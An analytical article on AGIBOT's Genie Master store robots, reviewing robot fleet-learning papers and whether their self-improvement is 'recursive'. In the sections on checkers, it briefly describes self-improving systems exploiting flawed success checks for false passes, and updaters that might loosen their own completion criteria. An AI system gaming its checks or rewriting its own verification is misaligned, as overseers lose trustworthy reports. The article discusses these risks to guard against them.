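Failed rollouts are useful because the critic learns by comparing them with successes. If every recorded reach for the hook ended well, the recordings would give the critic no basis for rating one reach below another. Corrections show how to move well from a bad position, which clean demonstrations don't include.

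The labels could also help the agent judge its own success, a weak point of AGIBOT's learning loop. 紫牛新闻 reports that researchers can use them to train reward models, which score progress during an attempt, before the final result is known. A model trained on hundreds of failures that look almost like successes might be better at detecting a packet balanced on the tip of a hook.

Such recordings are expensive to make. According to 董's *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年*, AGIBOT's Yao Maoqing told a conference in July that one real-world failure can mean losing parts or even a whole robot. Publishing 1,369 recordings spares other groups some of that expense.

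### Learning from 96 robots

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes Collective Experience Learning, which is very probably the fleet-learning method that AGIBOT scheduled for the day after GO-3 Preview. The researchers are from Tsinghua University, AGIBOT and the computing company Infinigence AI.

The method uses failures without a critic. It starts with a policy trained on human demonstrations and corrections. The robots then work on their own, and an operator marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The policy copies movements only from successful attempts. For each failure, the system takes up to three seconds of recording from just before the end and searches the successful attempts for moments with similar camera images and joint states. It selects the ten best matches, adds a second on either side of each, and trains on those stretches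 more often.

The system keeps a weight w for every recorded movement and updates it after a failure:

w_new = ρ × w_old + m

The number m is the share of the movement that lies inside a matching stretch, summed over all matches, and ρ = 0.88 makes old failures gradually count for less. If two movements start with a weight of 0.5 and only one falls inside a match, their weights become 1.44 and 0.44, so the policy trains on the matching movement more than three times as often. In the hook example, a dropped packet would lead to extra training on the moments when other robots got the packet over the tip.

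Yu and colleagues tested this on five tasks with AGIBOT's G2, the robot that works in the store. They trained a separate policy for each task, based on Physical Intelligence's π0, and tested each policy 120 times on two robots that were not used in training. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Robots | Demonstrations only | With human corrections | After fleet learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
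| Arranging flowers | 16 | 35.8 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 65.0 | 85.8 | 98.3 |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 15.8 | 60.0 | 97.5 |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 63.3 | 81.7 | 93.3 |
| Packaging a phone | 96 | 1.7 | 79.2 | 98.3 |
| Average | | 36.3 | 81.0 | 97.3 |

These success rates are for whole tasks, judged under strict rules, and packaging a phone takes ten steps. On average, human corrections account for almost three-quarters of the total rise. The fleet then removed most of the remaining failures, which is often the harder part of making a robot useful.

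In a test with 16 robots packaging phones, the robots improved only when the method also used their failures, which they never copied. They started at 79.2% and reached 86.7% with the full method, but fell to 64.2% when the team switched off the search and trained on all successes equally. Yu and colleagues also prove that the extra practice helps if the update is small enough and the search favours the stages at which the robot fails most often.

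### Small fleets got worse

Each robot collected data for the same length of time in every fleet. The success rate at packaging phones started at 79.2% and ended at 50.8% with 4 robots, 70.8% with 8, 86.7% with 16, 92.5% with 32, 95.0% with 64 and 98.3% with 96. The final failure rate was roughly inversely proportional to the number of robots. The improvement from 64 to 96 robots could be chance, since failures fell only from six to two per 120 attempts.

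With four or eight robots, learning made the policy worse. The same happened with two robots charging phones and with eight assembling stools. Yu and colleagues suggest that a small fleet collects too few kinds of success to match its failures. A small fleet might do well if it worked for longer, but they didn't test this. A retraining method can therefore fail in a shop with six robots, which is a reason to pool recordings from many shops.

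The paper also compares fleet learning with RECAP and with RLT, a reinforcement learning method that trained on one robot. Fleet learning beat both on all five tasks, by an average of about 12 percentage points, but it had far more data. For packaging phones, RECAP had 458 new attempts and 978 earlier ones, while the 96 robots made 9,834 in a day. RLT reached 85.0% on the same task after about 40 attempts, almost as good as the 16-robot fleet's 86.7%, but people controlled the robot for about 40% of RLT's training. So a few dozen attempts with a skilled person nearby can train a robot about as well as a day of attempts by 16 robots without one.

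### How much people helped

None of the experiments ran without people, though the kind of help changed.

| Experiment | Robots | Training at work | What people did during it | Share of control by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOP with HG-DAgger | 10 | 3 hours | Took over when a robot was about to fail | Not published |
| LWD | 16 | 4 hours | Took over when they judged it necessary | Not published |
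| Collective Experience Learning | up to 96 | 7 to 8 hours | Marked results, reset the scene, watched for danger | None |

The missing shares matter most for SOP, because its best results came from copying corrections. One person could look after many robots if they stepped in once an hour, but barely two if they stepped in every minute. For LWD, people had also supplied the demonstrations and play recordings that made up 80% of the data it learned from beforehand.

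Collective Experience Learning comes closest to a fleet that teaches itself, but only in its last stage. In the recordings from the previous stage, people supplied 40% to 75% of the movements, depending on the task. Even in the last stage, people had to judge all 9,834 attempts and put the phones, chargers and boxes back each time. The whole fleet stopped for an hour when the operators went to lunch. Outside that hour, an average of 65 of the 96 robots were moving at any time. Faults took up only 1.3% of the robots' time, so most of the idle robots were probably waiting for someone to reset the scene.

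A system for shops would have to replace both kinds of help, marking the results and resetting the task. Genie Master's agent could in principle mark the results, though its mistakes would then enter the training. Customers do some of the resetting when they empty the shelves that the robot has filled, but they don't put dropped packets back into its gripper for another try.

### Is any of this inside GO-3?

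AGIBOT doesn't appear to have confirmed that GO-3 Preview or Policy RSI uses SOP, LWD or Collective Experience Learning. 路 reports that GO-3 Preview learns at scale before, during and after post-training, but doesn't name a method. The papers on those three methods all start from models made by Physical Intelligence, a competitor, and none tests a GO model.

There are reasons to suspect a connection. Yao is a corresponding author of the October paper, and Ren Guanghui, who explained Policy RSI to the press, led AGIBOT's side of the project. AGIBOT had also promised learning from robot fleets when it launched GO-2. It has developed three ways of learning from robots at work and probably uses at least one of them in its main product.

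But Policy RSI, as Ren describes it, takes days to produce new weights, while SOP and LWD send them out continually during a session. The 17.7% gain over supervised fine-tuning that AGIBOT quoted in October doesn't match the gains in the later papers either. LWD's average gain was 19 points, or 25% in relative terms, and Collective Experience Learning's was 61 points. AGIBOT may therefore have used a different method, or one of these methods on other tasks.

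Collective Experience Learning alone can't solve another problem in the store. If no robot has ever hung a packet on a half-hidden hook, the search has no successful attempt to find, no matter how many failures it starts from. The agent's idea of using the wrist camera could produce the first few successes, which the fleet could then practise. None of the three papers tests this combination.

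## What other groups' experiments show about the two routes

*AdaRSI* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing whether training can build on an agent's ideas. Its agent first changes how it uses the robot's policy, then retrains the policy only for the steps that still fail. Several of the paper's authors worked or interned at AGIBOT, and one of the test robots was the company's A3U humanoid, so the work isn't independent. The other main experiments on the two routes come from outside the company.

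### Better results with the same weights

AdaRSI's first stage resembles Harness RSI. The agent writes tools and a procedure for each task around a fixed VLA, then tests and revises them. Wang and colleagues evaluated the result in RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. On the 16 tasks that combine familiar steps in new ways, each tried in 50 new scenes, the VLA alone succeeded 4.6% of the time. Adding an agent that hadn't developed any tools or procedures raised this to 5.9%, and letting the agent use the procedures it had developed raised it to 9.9%.

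On LIBERO-Pro 2.0, where the researchers picked disturbances that the VLA handled badly, the same three figures were 32.9%, 30.1% and 39.1%. Adding an agent did little by itself, so most of the gain came from what the agent had stored.

The real-robot tests included a problem much like the half-hidden hook. A small arm called SO-ARM101 failed all ten attempts to stack a medicine box turned by 90 degrees. The agent added code that turns the wrist before the gripper closes, and the arm then succeeded ten times out of ten with the same model weights. On the A3U, the procedures the agent developed raised successes from 123 to 138 out of 150 attempts. In 120 of those attempts, the objects or containers differed from those in the VLA's demonstrations. But the agent seems to have worked on at least some of these variants during development, so the gain may not carry over to objects that are also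 new to the agent.

In *PyRUA-REAL*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) let agents develop programs on two real Franka arms for eight tasks, including stacking blocks, folding a towel and plugging in a network cable. One agent plans the experiments, and another writes the code and runs it. They store facts about the workspace, records of what failed and why, and working code. For seven tasks, they produced programs that run without a language model. The first success took between 1.5 and 45 hours.

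The programs kept improving after that. Success at stacking and unstacking five blocks rose from 88.7% to 98.7%, and the median time for a cycle fell from 285 to 156 seconds. The paper's headline success rate of 91.1% pools attempts by many versions of the programs, so it doesn't describe any finished program.

A program also avoids the delay of consulting an agent at every step. An agent that wrote code during the stacking job took 13.7 minutes, 10.6 of them thinking, while the finished program took about three. For simple, frequent jobs, a program could be an option between a written rule and retraining. With the network cable, the program failed in all four attempts, while a workflow in which a model made decisions between the movements succeeded in 10 of 17.

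Wang and colleagues also tested whether old code helps with new tasks. Average success across eight new tasks was 21.3% without a library of earlier skills and 40.0% with it. Two tasks gained 50 percentage points each, together making up two-thirds of the total gain, and three gained nothing. The task names match RoboDojo's, so these tests probably ran in simulation.

Another of their experiments supports AGIBOT's decision to send the agent detailed feedback. Agents revised programs for four simulated tasks five times. When the feedback included little more than whether each attempt succeeded, the final programs succeeded in 11 of 72 tests. That number was 33 when the agents received numerical data on the robot and objects, and 39 when they received video and joint movements. Each combination of task and feedback had only one development session, so luck may explain some of the difference.

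### How much of the gain is learning from failure?

A robot can improve over several rounds without learning much from its failures if the system tries several versions and keeps the best. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) used simulation to separate this effect from learning from failure. A strong model wrote a skill as code, tested it, and repaired it if needed. The researchers then froze the code and tested it on 100 newly drawn layouts. To pass, a skill needed at least 95 successes and no safety stops, such as a stop for pushing an object out of the workspace.

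Claude Code passed in 7 of 20 development runs, covering four of the seven tasks. Five of the seven passing skills were first drafts that needed no repair. Three of the frozen skills later succeeded in 148 of 150 attempts on new layouts of the same tasks, with no model running. Bai and colleagues didn't test them on new tasks.

In eight development runs, they compared each repaired version with a fresh rewrite that used none of the earlier work. Repair did better on average in all eight, by about 15 points per round on layouts hidden from the model. But when they compared only the best version from each side, repair won five times and rewriting won three. Repair's main advantage was reliability, since a few lucky rewrites were just as good.

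In a follow-up on one hard task, repair beat rewriting by an average of 10.2 successes on 45 hidden layouts. Models that inherited the previous version, but not the detailed evaluation of its failures, still gained 8.7 of these. This suggests that keeping working code matters a great deal, and that a store robot's progress isn't all due to good diagnosis. It doesn't show that failures are useless, because these models could still run their own practice attempts.

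### Retraining on real robots

In AdaRSI's second stage, the agent collects recordings of its own successes at a difficult step. It trains a temporary copy of the VLA on them and keeps the recordings only if the copy does better in validation tests. A specialist trained on the accepted recordings handles the chosen steps, and the original VLA handles the rest.

This raised average success on the new kitchen combinations from 9.9% to 13.3%, but the net gain came entirely from one task, sorting bottles for recycling, which went from 0% to 54%. Gains and losses on the other 15 tasks cancelled out exactly. Retraining explains only part of the bottle result, because the revised procedure succeeded 14 times in 50 with the old weights and 27 times in 50 with the specialist. The evidence from LIBERO-Pro 2.0 is stronger. Success rose from 29.3% to 51.7% where the agent chose to use a specialist and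 stayed at 47.1% elsewhere.

On the A3U, the agent detected that the robot sometimes knocked over a cola bottle. It collected 20 recordings of a fallen bottle being picked up under direct control of the arm, then trained a specialist on them. This turned the agent's approach into a trained skill, but total successes rose only from 138 to 142 in 150 attempts, which could be chance.

Physical Intelligence's experiments are closer to ordinary work. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, used RECAP, the method that AGIBOT's researchers later tested against their own. A second network, the value function, estimates how many steps remain until the task is finished and counts a failure as a very large number. The advantage of a movement compares that estimate before and after it:

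A = (steps remaining before) − (steps remaining after) − (steps taken)

Suppose the network estimates that hanging a packet will take another 500 steps. If the robot moves for 50 steps and the estimate falls to 400, the advantage is +50. If it drops the packet during those 50 steps and the estimate rises to 700, the advantage is −250. Training labels each movement positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and negative otherwise. The policy learns from both kinds but receives the "positive" label when it runs the robot, so it can learn from failures without copying them.

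Amin and colleagues trained robots to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. Adding experience from the robots' own attempts more than doubled successes per hour on espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. In a separate test, the robot at first often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no human corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time under a strict standard.

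More experience didn't always help immediately. In box assembly, each round used 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them. The number of boxes per hour fell after the first round, then reached twice the starting level after the second. By contrast, *RoboCoEvo* (2026) reports improvements in both rounds on every benchmark, with a larger gain in success rate in the first. A shop that tried Policy RSI for only one round could therefore misjudge it.

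In Amin and colleagues' experiments, people still judged the results, reset the scene and made some of the corrections. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) automates most of that work. Coding agents first use human feedback and a few minutes of labelled recordings to build an automatic reset and a success check, which they can't change afterwards. They then run experiments on the robots, read the logs and rewrite the training code without further help.

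ENPIRE reached 99% success on tasks such as putting pins into 4-millimetre holes and cutting a zip tie, but that measure allows eight retries, so it can't be compared with a first-attempt rate. If a robot had eight independent tries, a 44% chance of success on each would be enough to finish 99% of its jobs. ENPIRE's tries weren't independent, because the robot could respond to its previous mistake. Using eight robots instead of one cut the time to near-perfect pin insertion from over 1.5 hours to about 40 minutes.

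The coding agents also had more trouble with real robots than with simulation. All three learned to push a T-shaped block into place in a simulator, but two failed with a real block.

### Which tests resemble the store?

| Experiment | What changes | Setting | Time scale | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaRSI | Procedures, then weights | Simulation and two kinds of real robot | Short test attempts | None |
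| PyRUA-REAL | Programs and stored experience | Two real arms in a laboratory | Hours to ten days per task | None |
| Compile Once, Run Cheap | Programs | Simulation | Hours to about three days per run | None |
| ENPIRE | Training code, weights and programs | Up to eight real robot stations | Under an hour to about five hours per task | None |
| π*0.6 | Weights | Real robots, including in homes and a factory | Working runs of up to 13 hours | None reported |

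π*0.6 comes closest to the store as a workplace, since its robots assembled boxes that a factory really used for packaging. PyRUA-REAL comes closest in the days of practice, but nobody was waiting for its arms to finish. The customers in AGIBOT's store make its test harder.

The tasks and scoring rules differ, so the success rates in these experiments can't be used to rank the methods or put the store's 85.7% in context. The comparisons within each experiment are more useful. They support both routes in principle and give better evidence for retraining than the store does.

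### Failures that pass as successes

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for judging success, points out that one error in judgment can enter a self-improving system's training data, the comparison between policies, the training reward and the decision about what to do next.

As a robot's policy improves, its remaining failures can become harder to detect. In a controlled test with a tray, *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) found that an improving policy left fewer failures in which the object hovered instead of resting in the tray. But the fixed visual judge passed as successes a larger share of the failures that remained, mostly below the tray's rim, where the camera had a poor view. For example, a judge that once passed 8 of 40 failures might later pass 4 of 10, which is fewer in total but double the share. AGIBOT would need to test its checker again after each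 improvement.

An imperfect checker can still be useful. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that training against a fixed checker made for the task raised success by about 16 points without increasing wrong-object errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training with automatic checks, concludes that random errors mostly delay learning, but errors that the model can exploit to gain a false pass can make training stall or collapse.

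Checks can also reject correct actions. In PyRUA-REAL's tic-tac-toe task, the vision program mistook two touching rings for one and rejected a correct move. Retraining the arm would have wasted time, because the error was in the vision program.

The usual remedy is to add a second source of evidence. ENPIRE's agents used two camera views to check a zip tie, and combined vision, depth and force to check a pin. For a packet, tugging gently and measuring the force would probably help more than taking another photograph from the same angle.

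Someone also has to fix the evaluator when it is wrong. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026), an agent worked on a robot's skills for 123 rounds, but only people could change the system that evaluated those skills. After they corrected it to report that no camera could see the target, the agent dropped its previous approach and asked for a way to choose a better viewpoint. This closely resembles the hook case, except that people had to make the diagnosis possible.

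### Lessons that fit only one shelf

A correct lesson can still be too narrow to work reliably in new situations. In one of Bai and colleagues' runs, a skill for placing a pair of shoes succeeded on 42 of 44 development layouts but only 78 of 100 new ones. To address this, they kept some layouts hidden from the model. AGIBOT could similarly leave a few shelves out of the robot's practice in quiet hours and record its first attempts at those shelves.

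Telling the agent how much variety to expect also seems to help. In PyRUA-REAL's simulated tests, agents revised their programs after receiving the limits of the workspace and the possible positions and angles of the targets. Average success on new scenes rose by 11 to 37 points, depending on the category. The agents also had more time to explore, so this information may not explain the whole gain. Success on one task, swapping blocks, fell from 68.2% to 59.1%.

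### Lost skills and shared mistakes

AdaRSI gives a possible example of retraining that damages an old skill. On a fruit-washing task, the revised procedure succeeded in 22 of 50 trials with the original weights and 16 of 50 with the specialist, though the drop could be chance. In another comparison, retraining every manipulation step gave 11.1% success on the new kitchen combinations, while retraining only selected steps gave 13.3% and took about a third of the computing time.

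AdaRSI limits the possible damage by keeping the original VLA for everything outside the selected steps. Amin and colleagues instead restart each round from the original pre-trained model and train it on all the data collected for the task, because this helped avoid drift over several rounds. But they didn't measure whether a policy trained to fold laundry became worse at other jobs.

Forgetting may be less of a danger than it was with older networks. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) cites a paper whose title describes pre-trained VLAs as "surprisingly resistant to forgetting". Old skills still need testing, and *Physical AI* (2026) notes that training in batches leaves time for independent checks on the robot between updates.

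A fault in a shared update can affect the whole fleet, as when Collective Experience Learning made small fleets worse. ENPIRE's stations have some protection because each keeps its own version of the code, and its agent chooses which changes to copy from the others. The drawback is that with more robots, the agents spent more time reading each other's work and used their robots less.

A short test before release would miss many rare faults. In Bai and colleagues' exam, a skill with a 1% chance of a safety stop per attempt would have a 37% chance of completing 100 attempts without one. At the pace of AGIBOT's broadcast, a fault that common could occur about ten times a day. Giving the update to one robot first, preferably on a quiet shift, would be safer.

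### Keeping a change only on evidence

Wang, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *RegenHarness*, propose a rule for deciding which changes to keep when a system that controls a four-legged inspection robot improves itself. The rule applies to changes to the harness, not the weights. The system can revise its task templates, its recovery methods, and how it chooses skills and information for the agent.

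Each proposed change must list the records that prompted it, its intended effect, and the version to return to if it fails. The new version replaces the old one only if it preserves the safety and evidence rules, does no worse on a fixed set of checks, improves a measure chosen in advance, and is authorised for release. A robot finishes its current mission on the version it started with, so its rules don't change halfway through a job.

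The updater can't loosen the test for accepting a change, the check that a task is complete, or the lower-level safety limits. In the hook example, it could propose using the wrist camera earlier, but it couldn't propose counting a loosely hung packet as a success.

The completion check uses evidence from the robot's work, and the verifier doesn't receive the planner's claim of success. In one of the team's navigation tests, the robot had to go around a circuit and return to its starting point. It began about 0.23 metres from the goal, inside the 0.40-metre limit for arrival, so a check of position alone could have passed before the robot moved. The actual check also required the robot to leave first.

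RegenHarness's rule, which stops the updater from changing a check, would address a gap in AGIBOT's published account of Harness RSI, where the daily review can write its own completion criteria. But the rule also preserves any mistake already in the check, such as a table-cleaning check that doesn't account for a customer's lunch. People need a separate way to correct the check, and they should then retest any rules the robot learned under the old one.

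Such reviews also take time. In PyRUA-REAL, the median wait between one physical trial and the next was 16.9 minutes when another agent had to approve each program, and 3.4 minutes without that step. Reviewing a rule once a day, before it reaches the other robots, would take much less time than reviewing every practice attempt.

Wang and colleagues demonstrated RegenHarness on a real warehouse inspection, but they describe its self-improvement rule without reporting a test of it. They propose comparing an accepted update with the old version on tasks not used to produce the update, with the same model and robot skills for both. The test would measure new failures, false completions and the effort needed to recover.

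## Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement

IT之家 reported that when AGIBOT released Genie Master, it claimed to be the first in its industry to verify "Physical RSI" in a real business, outside simulation and the laboratory. A robot that learns to bring its wrist camera up to a half-hidden hook has improved itself. For the improvement to be recursive, the robot must also get better at finding such solutions. In 物理Ai社's November essay, Chen Yingcong, a scientist at the robotics company 诺因智能, compared this distinction to the difference between speed and acceleration.

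### What the strict definition requires

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, define the term for robots. They write the state of a robot after k rounds of work and improvement as

S_k = (Θ_k, H_k, Φ_k, D_k)

Θ stands for the weights of the models that the robot uses at work, and H for the harness around them. D is a store of experience, with records of both the work and earlier attempts at improvement. Φ is the improvement procedure, which has three stages:

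Φ_k = (Adapt_k, Train_k, Ver_k)

Adapt rewrites the harness, Train selects experience and retrains the weights, and Ver (for "verify") decides which changes to keep. In each round the robot works, its new records turn D_k into D_{k+1}, and the procedure produces the next version of the robot:

(Θ_{k+1}, H_{k+1}, Φ_{k+1}) = Φ_k(Θ_k, H_k, Φ_k; D_{k+1})

The procedure Φ_k is among its own inputs, so it can rewrite itself. For instance, Adapt might learn to check whether the target was visible to a camera before attributing a failure to the grip.

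An independent evaluator scores the result, using tasks and a scoring rule Q that the procedure can't read, train on or change. J_Q(Θ_k, H_k) is the robot's score after round k. Zhou and colleagues say that a robot performs physical self-improvement over K rounds if it meets three conditions:

1. The procedure makes at least one lasting change to the weights or the harness, and no person writes into the weights, the harness or the procedure.
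2. The changes behind the gain depend on what happened when the robot acted, in the real world or in a physics simulator.
3. The final score is higher than the first: J_Q(Θ_K, H_K) > J_Q(Θ_0, H_0).

Recursive self-improvement requires two more things. First, the procedure must be able to change its own stages, and later rounds must use the changed version. Second, each new procedure Φ_k must produce a higher-scoring robot than the previous procedure Φ_{k−1} when both start with the same robot, experience and budget, and the gain must hold across tasks.

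A task counts as new only if it needs a new skill or a new order of skills. Hanging a packet on a different shelf is the same task, but if the robot must first open a cabinet to get the packet, the task is new. The levels depend on what changes and where the gain appears.

| Level | What the system changes by itself | Where it shows a gain |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing lasting, or only with people's corrections or labels | Not applicable |
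| L1 | Weights or harness | The same task |
| L2 | The improvement procedure | The same task |
| L3 | Weights or harness | Other tasks |
| L4 | The improvement procedure | Other tasks |
| L5 | As L4, and each new procedure beats the last in a controlled, independent test | Other tasks |

Zhou and colleagues found no system in the literature that demonstrates Physical RSI in this sense. They don't discuss Genie Master.

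### Genie Master, part by part

| Part | Counterpart in AGIBOT's system | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (Θ) | GO-3 Preview and the agent's own model | Policy RSI retrains the policy |
| Harness (H) | Prompts, memory and rules | Harness RSI rewrites them |
| Experience (D) | Records of successes and failures | Grows as the robot works |
| Adapt | The agent's diagnosis and the daily review | None |
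| Train | Data preparation and the training run | None |
| Ver | Checks on attempts, data and updates | Possibly, through the completion criteria |
| Independent evaluator | None described | None |

AGIBOT describes changes to the weights and the harness, so they are self-improvement. Retraining the policy every few days doesn't make Policy RSI recursive if the training method stays the same. By the same reasoning, Zhou and colleagues don't count repeatedly refitting a critic as a change to the procedure.

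The completion criteria are the closest to an exception. They belong to the harness as long as the robot uses them only to decide when to stop working. But if they also determine which recordings become training data, the daily review changes part of the improvement procedure whenever it rewrites them. AGIBOT hasn't said whether they do. Even then, an outside evaluator would have to show that the new criteria led to better robots.

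The agent's choice of what to practise is a weaker candidate for recursive self-improvement. Practising hooks on Monday and coffee lids on Tuesday can follow from one unchanged rule, such as "practise whatever failed most". The procedure would change if the agent found that the robot learned faster under a different rule and kept using that rule.

The store trial may not meet even the conditions for ordinary self-improvement. It took place in the real world, and the reported success rate rose. But the robot practised in the same store where it was tested, and nobody outside the system is known to have scored the results. If engineers edited the harness during the trial, as they did at some point when they gave the fetching robot a timed patrol, the trial would also fail the first condition. AGIBOT could avoid this problem by measuring over a period in which nobody changed the software.

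If the company's account is accurate, the trial fits best at L1. Reaching L3 would require a gain on a task with a different sequence of skills and evidence that a stored lesson contributed to it. AGIBOT's three published fleet experiments are much better documented, but they belong at L0 because people corrected the robots or marked the results. The scale ranks systems by how much they do without people, regardless of how well the results were measured.

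### Looser meanings of the term

AGIBOT's use of the label has some precedent. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2015 classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which "weak RSI" means better performance within a fixed method, with diminishing returns, and "strong RSI" means improving the ability to improve. The paper concludes that no deployed system has convincingly reached strong RSI. Genie Master would fit the weak kind fairly well.

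Bai and colleagues note that researchers on software agents now use "recursive self-improvement" for loops that improve the prompts, tools or memory around a fixed model. Harness RSI is such a loop. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a broader definition, in which AI helps with its own research and development, and the resulting systems help even more. An agent that diagnoses a missed hook in place of an engineer does a small part of that research and development. But this definition also requires the improved system to speed up the next round of development, and AGIBOT has published no evidence that it does.

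AGIBOT can reasonably call its programme "RSI". The word "verified" is harder to defend, because on the weak reading the company verified something many other groups have also done, and on the strong reading it hasn't reported the necessary test.

### Few systems change how they improve

In *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, a survey from November 2026, Dong, Xia and colleagues show how common the weaker kind is. They reviewed work in robotics, virtual agents, language models and computer vision, concentrating on systems in which a general-purpose model makes the main decisions. They counted a system as self-improving only if it changed its own model, harness or body, or the virtual environment it practises in, and reused the change over repeated cycles. For each system, they recorded what changed, what the system learned from, what determined whether a change was kept, and whether the change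 was reused on other tasks.

Dong and colleagues list 29 systems in their table on memory, tools and orchestration, and label seven of them recursive because their changes extend to the improvement process itself. One of the seven, MEMENTO, evolves the evaluator that scores its candidate programs. Dong and colleagues found one more recursive system among those that design robot bodies. It keeps rules from earlier designs and uses them to propose new designs.

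The label "recursive" describes what changed but doesn't show that the change helped. No system in the survey was compared with a copy that had the same starting point and budget but a fixed improvement process. The survey also found no robot system that revises its training pipeline and then uses the revised version on later tasks, which would be the most direct way to make something like Policy RSI recursive.

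Genie Master and GO-3 Preview don't appear in the survey's comparison tables of self-improving systems, probably in part because AGIBOT hasn't published a paper on either. Genie Master would probably fit the survey's scope if its agent runs on a general-purpose model. Harness RSI would then count as "context improvement" and Policy RSI as "policy model improvement". Both are ordinary self-improvement unless they also change the improvement process. A system's name doesn't reliably show whether its self-improvement is recursive. EmbodiedRSI makes a recursive update, according to Dong and colleagues, while the similarly named EmbodiRSI improves a policy by a fixed method.

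The boundary can be hard to draw when one agent both does the work and improves it. NVIDIA's ASPIRE keeps guidance from past repairs and reads it when writing new robot programs. Zhou and colleagues count this library as part of the harness, whereas Dong and colleagues call ASPIRE recursive because the stored guidance shapes later repairs. Genie Master raises the same question. The rule about small, hidden targets is part of the harness if the agent reads it only when hanging a packet. But if the agent also reads it when working out why the robot spilled coffee, the stored experience is starting to affect how it diagnoses failures. AGIBOT hasn't published enough to tell which happens.

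### Who controls the improvement

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a paper by Duan and colleagues, has another five-level scale. Bai and colleagues summarise its levels as running from carrying out improvements to improving the improvement process itself. They place their own system at the first three levels and don't claim the fifth.

陈 (2026), in *最先跑通具身智能RSI的，未必是模型最强的公司*, explains that the scale tracks how far control over improvement has passed from people to AI. 陈 places the leading publicly known work on robots mostly at levels 2 and 3, and says level 4 appears mainly in simulation. 陈 wrote this in September, a month before Genie Master came out. These levels also differ from those of Zhou and colleagues, whose L3 means a gain on other tasks.

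陈 asks who sets the goals, chooses the experiments, gathers the experience, checks the results and decides what to change next. In AGIBOT's store, the agent seems to control much of each round, including choosing what to practice and judging the practice, while people set the tasks and designed the loop. Who approves the changes is still unknown.

### The sceptics, and the speed of a robot arm

物理Ai社 interviewed technical managers at four robotics companies, including AGIBOT, for an essay on the question. It concluded that most of what robots can show so far is self-improvement, and that calling it "recursive" requires more evidence. It argued that companies should describe today's results accurately instead of crediting them with abilities that might come later.

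The same essay reports a more severe objection from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. In an interview with the investment firm Radical Ventures, LeCun argued that code and mathematics are relatively easy to check, but that when an improvement must be tested in the real world, the speed of experiments limits the whole process. For example, a smarter agent doesn't shorten the time a packet takes to hang, fall and be picked up again.

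Suppose one round of Policy RSI takes three days, two for the robots' attempts and one for analysis and training. Even if the analysis and training took no time, a round would take two days, so improvement would be at most 1.5 times as fast. A better agent could gain more by choosing more informative attempts, and a company can run more robots at once. But in AGIBOT's restocking experiment, four robots learned much less than four times as fast as one.

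LeCun's point is a strong argument against runaway acceleration, but it doesn't rule out recursion. A procedure that needs 50 attempts where its predecessor needed 100 is better even if each attempt is slow. X Square Robot (自变量机器人), another company interviewed, similarly called the direction real but "unlimited acceleration" a fantasy, and compared robot learning to compound interest.

### AGIBOT's case

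AGIBOT's practical argument doesn't depend on the strict definition of recursive self-improvement. According to 第一财经, the company says improvement after deployment lays the groundwork for copying robots' work across settings. Ren Guanghui told 物理Ai社 that the store was also meant to test whether experience could be reused to make later work steadier.

That could shorten later learning even if the improvement procedure never changed. A robot that has learned to look closely at small, hidden targets might need only a few attempts to learn a new shelf, compared with dozens for its first. After robots have worked in a hundred shops, a new shop might contain few problems that none of them had met before. A shop owner would see the same result as if the robot had become better at learning.

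The difference matters for forecasting, though. Stored experience should help less as the robot runs out of familiar problems, and an unfamiliar job might take as long to learn as before. A better learning procedure could help with unfamiliar jobs too.

An experiment on a simulated arm shows how hard it is to get from one to the other. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, Yang and Xu (2026) kept a language model fixed and let the system rewrite only the rules and facts that the model read, much as in Harness RSI. On 99 test episodes with unfamiliar skill sequences, the harnesses from five improvement runs succeeded 18 to 42 more times than the original, which meets the standard for L3. The arm had learned mainly to get more done with each of its limited requests to the language model, and less about its own body.

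Yang and Xu then let the system rewrite its instructions for improving the harness. At first it filled them with operating advice for that arm. The researchers added a rule that the instructions had to apply to any robot, and the system then adopted one new version. Robots improved under the new version scored higher, but with only three runs for each version, the difference could have been due to chance. These robots also touched the table in two test episodes, compared with none under the old version, so they failed a safety criterion the researchers had set in advance.

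The question is also unsettled for software agents, which can run experiments far faster than robots. 陈 describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco that produced seven successively better versions of a research agent in 100 rounds without human intervention. But Weco concluded that its results didn't show that the better agents were reliably better at making further improvements.

### The measurement that would decide it

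AGIBOT could give a robot several new tasks in turn and count the attempts it needs to master each one, with mastery defined as, say, 18 successes in 20 attempts. A falling count would show that the robot was learning faster. To find out why, the company would need three groups of robots. The invented numbers below show what it might find.

| New task | Memory and training reset before each task | Experience kept, procedure fixed | Experience kept, procedure free to change |
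|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 attempts | 100 attempts | 100 attempts |
| Second | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Third | 100 | 55 | 45 |
| Fourth | 100 | 50 | 30 |

The gap between the first two groups would measure how much stored experience helps, which is the practical benefit AGIBOT argues for. A gap between the last two groups would suggest recursion but not prove it, because by the fourth task the third group would also have gathered different experience. The researchers would therefore run the old and new procedures from the same saved copy of a robot and its records, with equal budgets, and compare the results on further tasks. To meet the definition fully, they would have to repeat this comparison for each new version of the procedure.

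Different robots should get the tasks in different orders, in case the later tasks are easier. Someone outside the loop should score the results. The count should include human help and computing time as well as attempts, since a robot could need fewer attempts just because its agent ran for an hour before each one.

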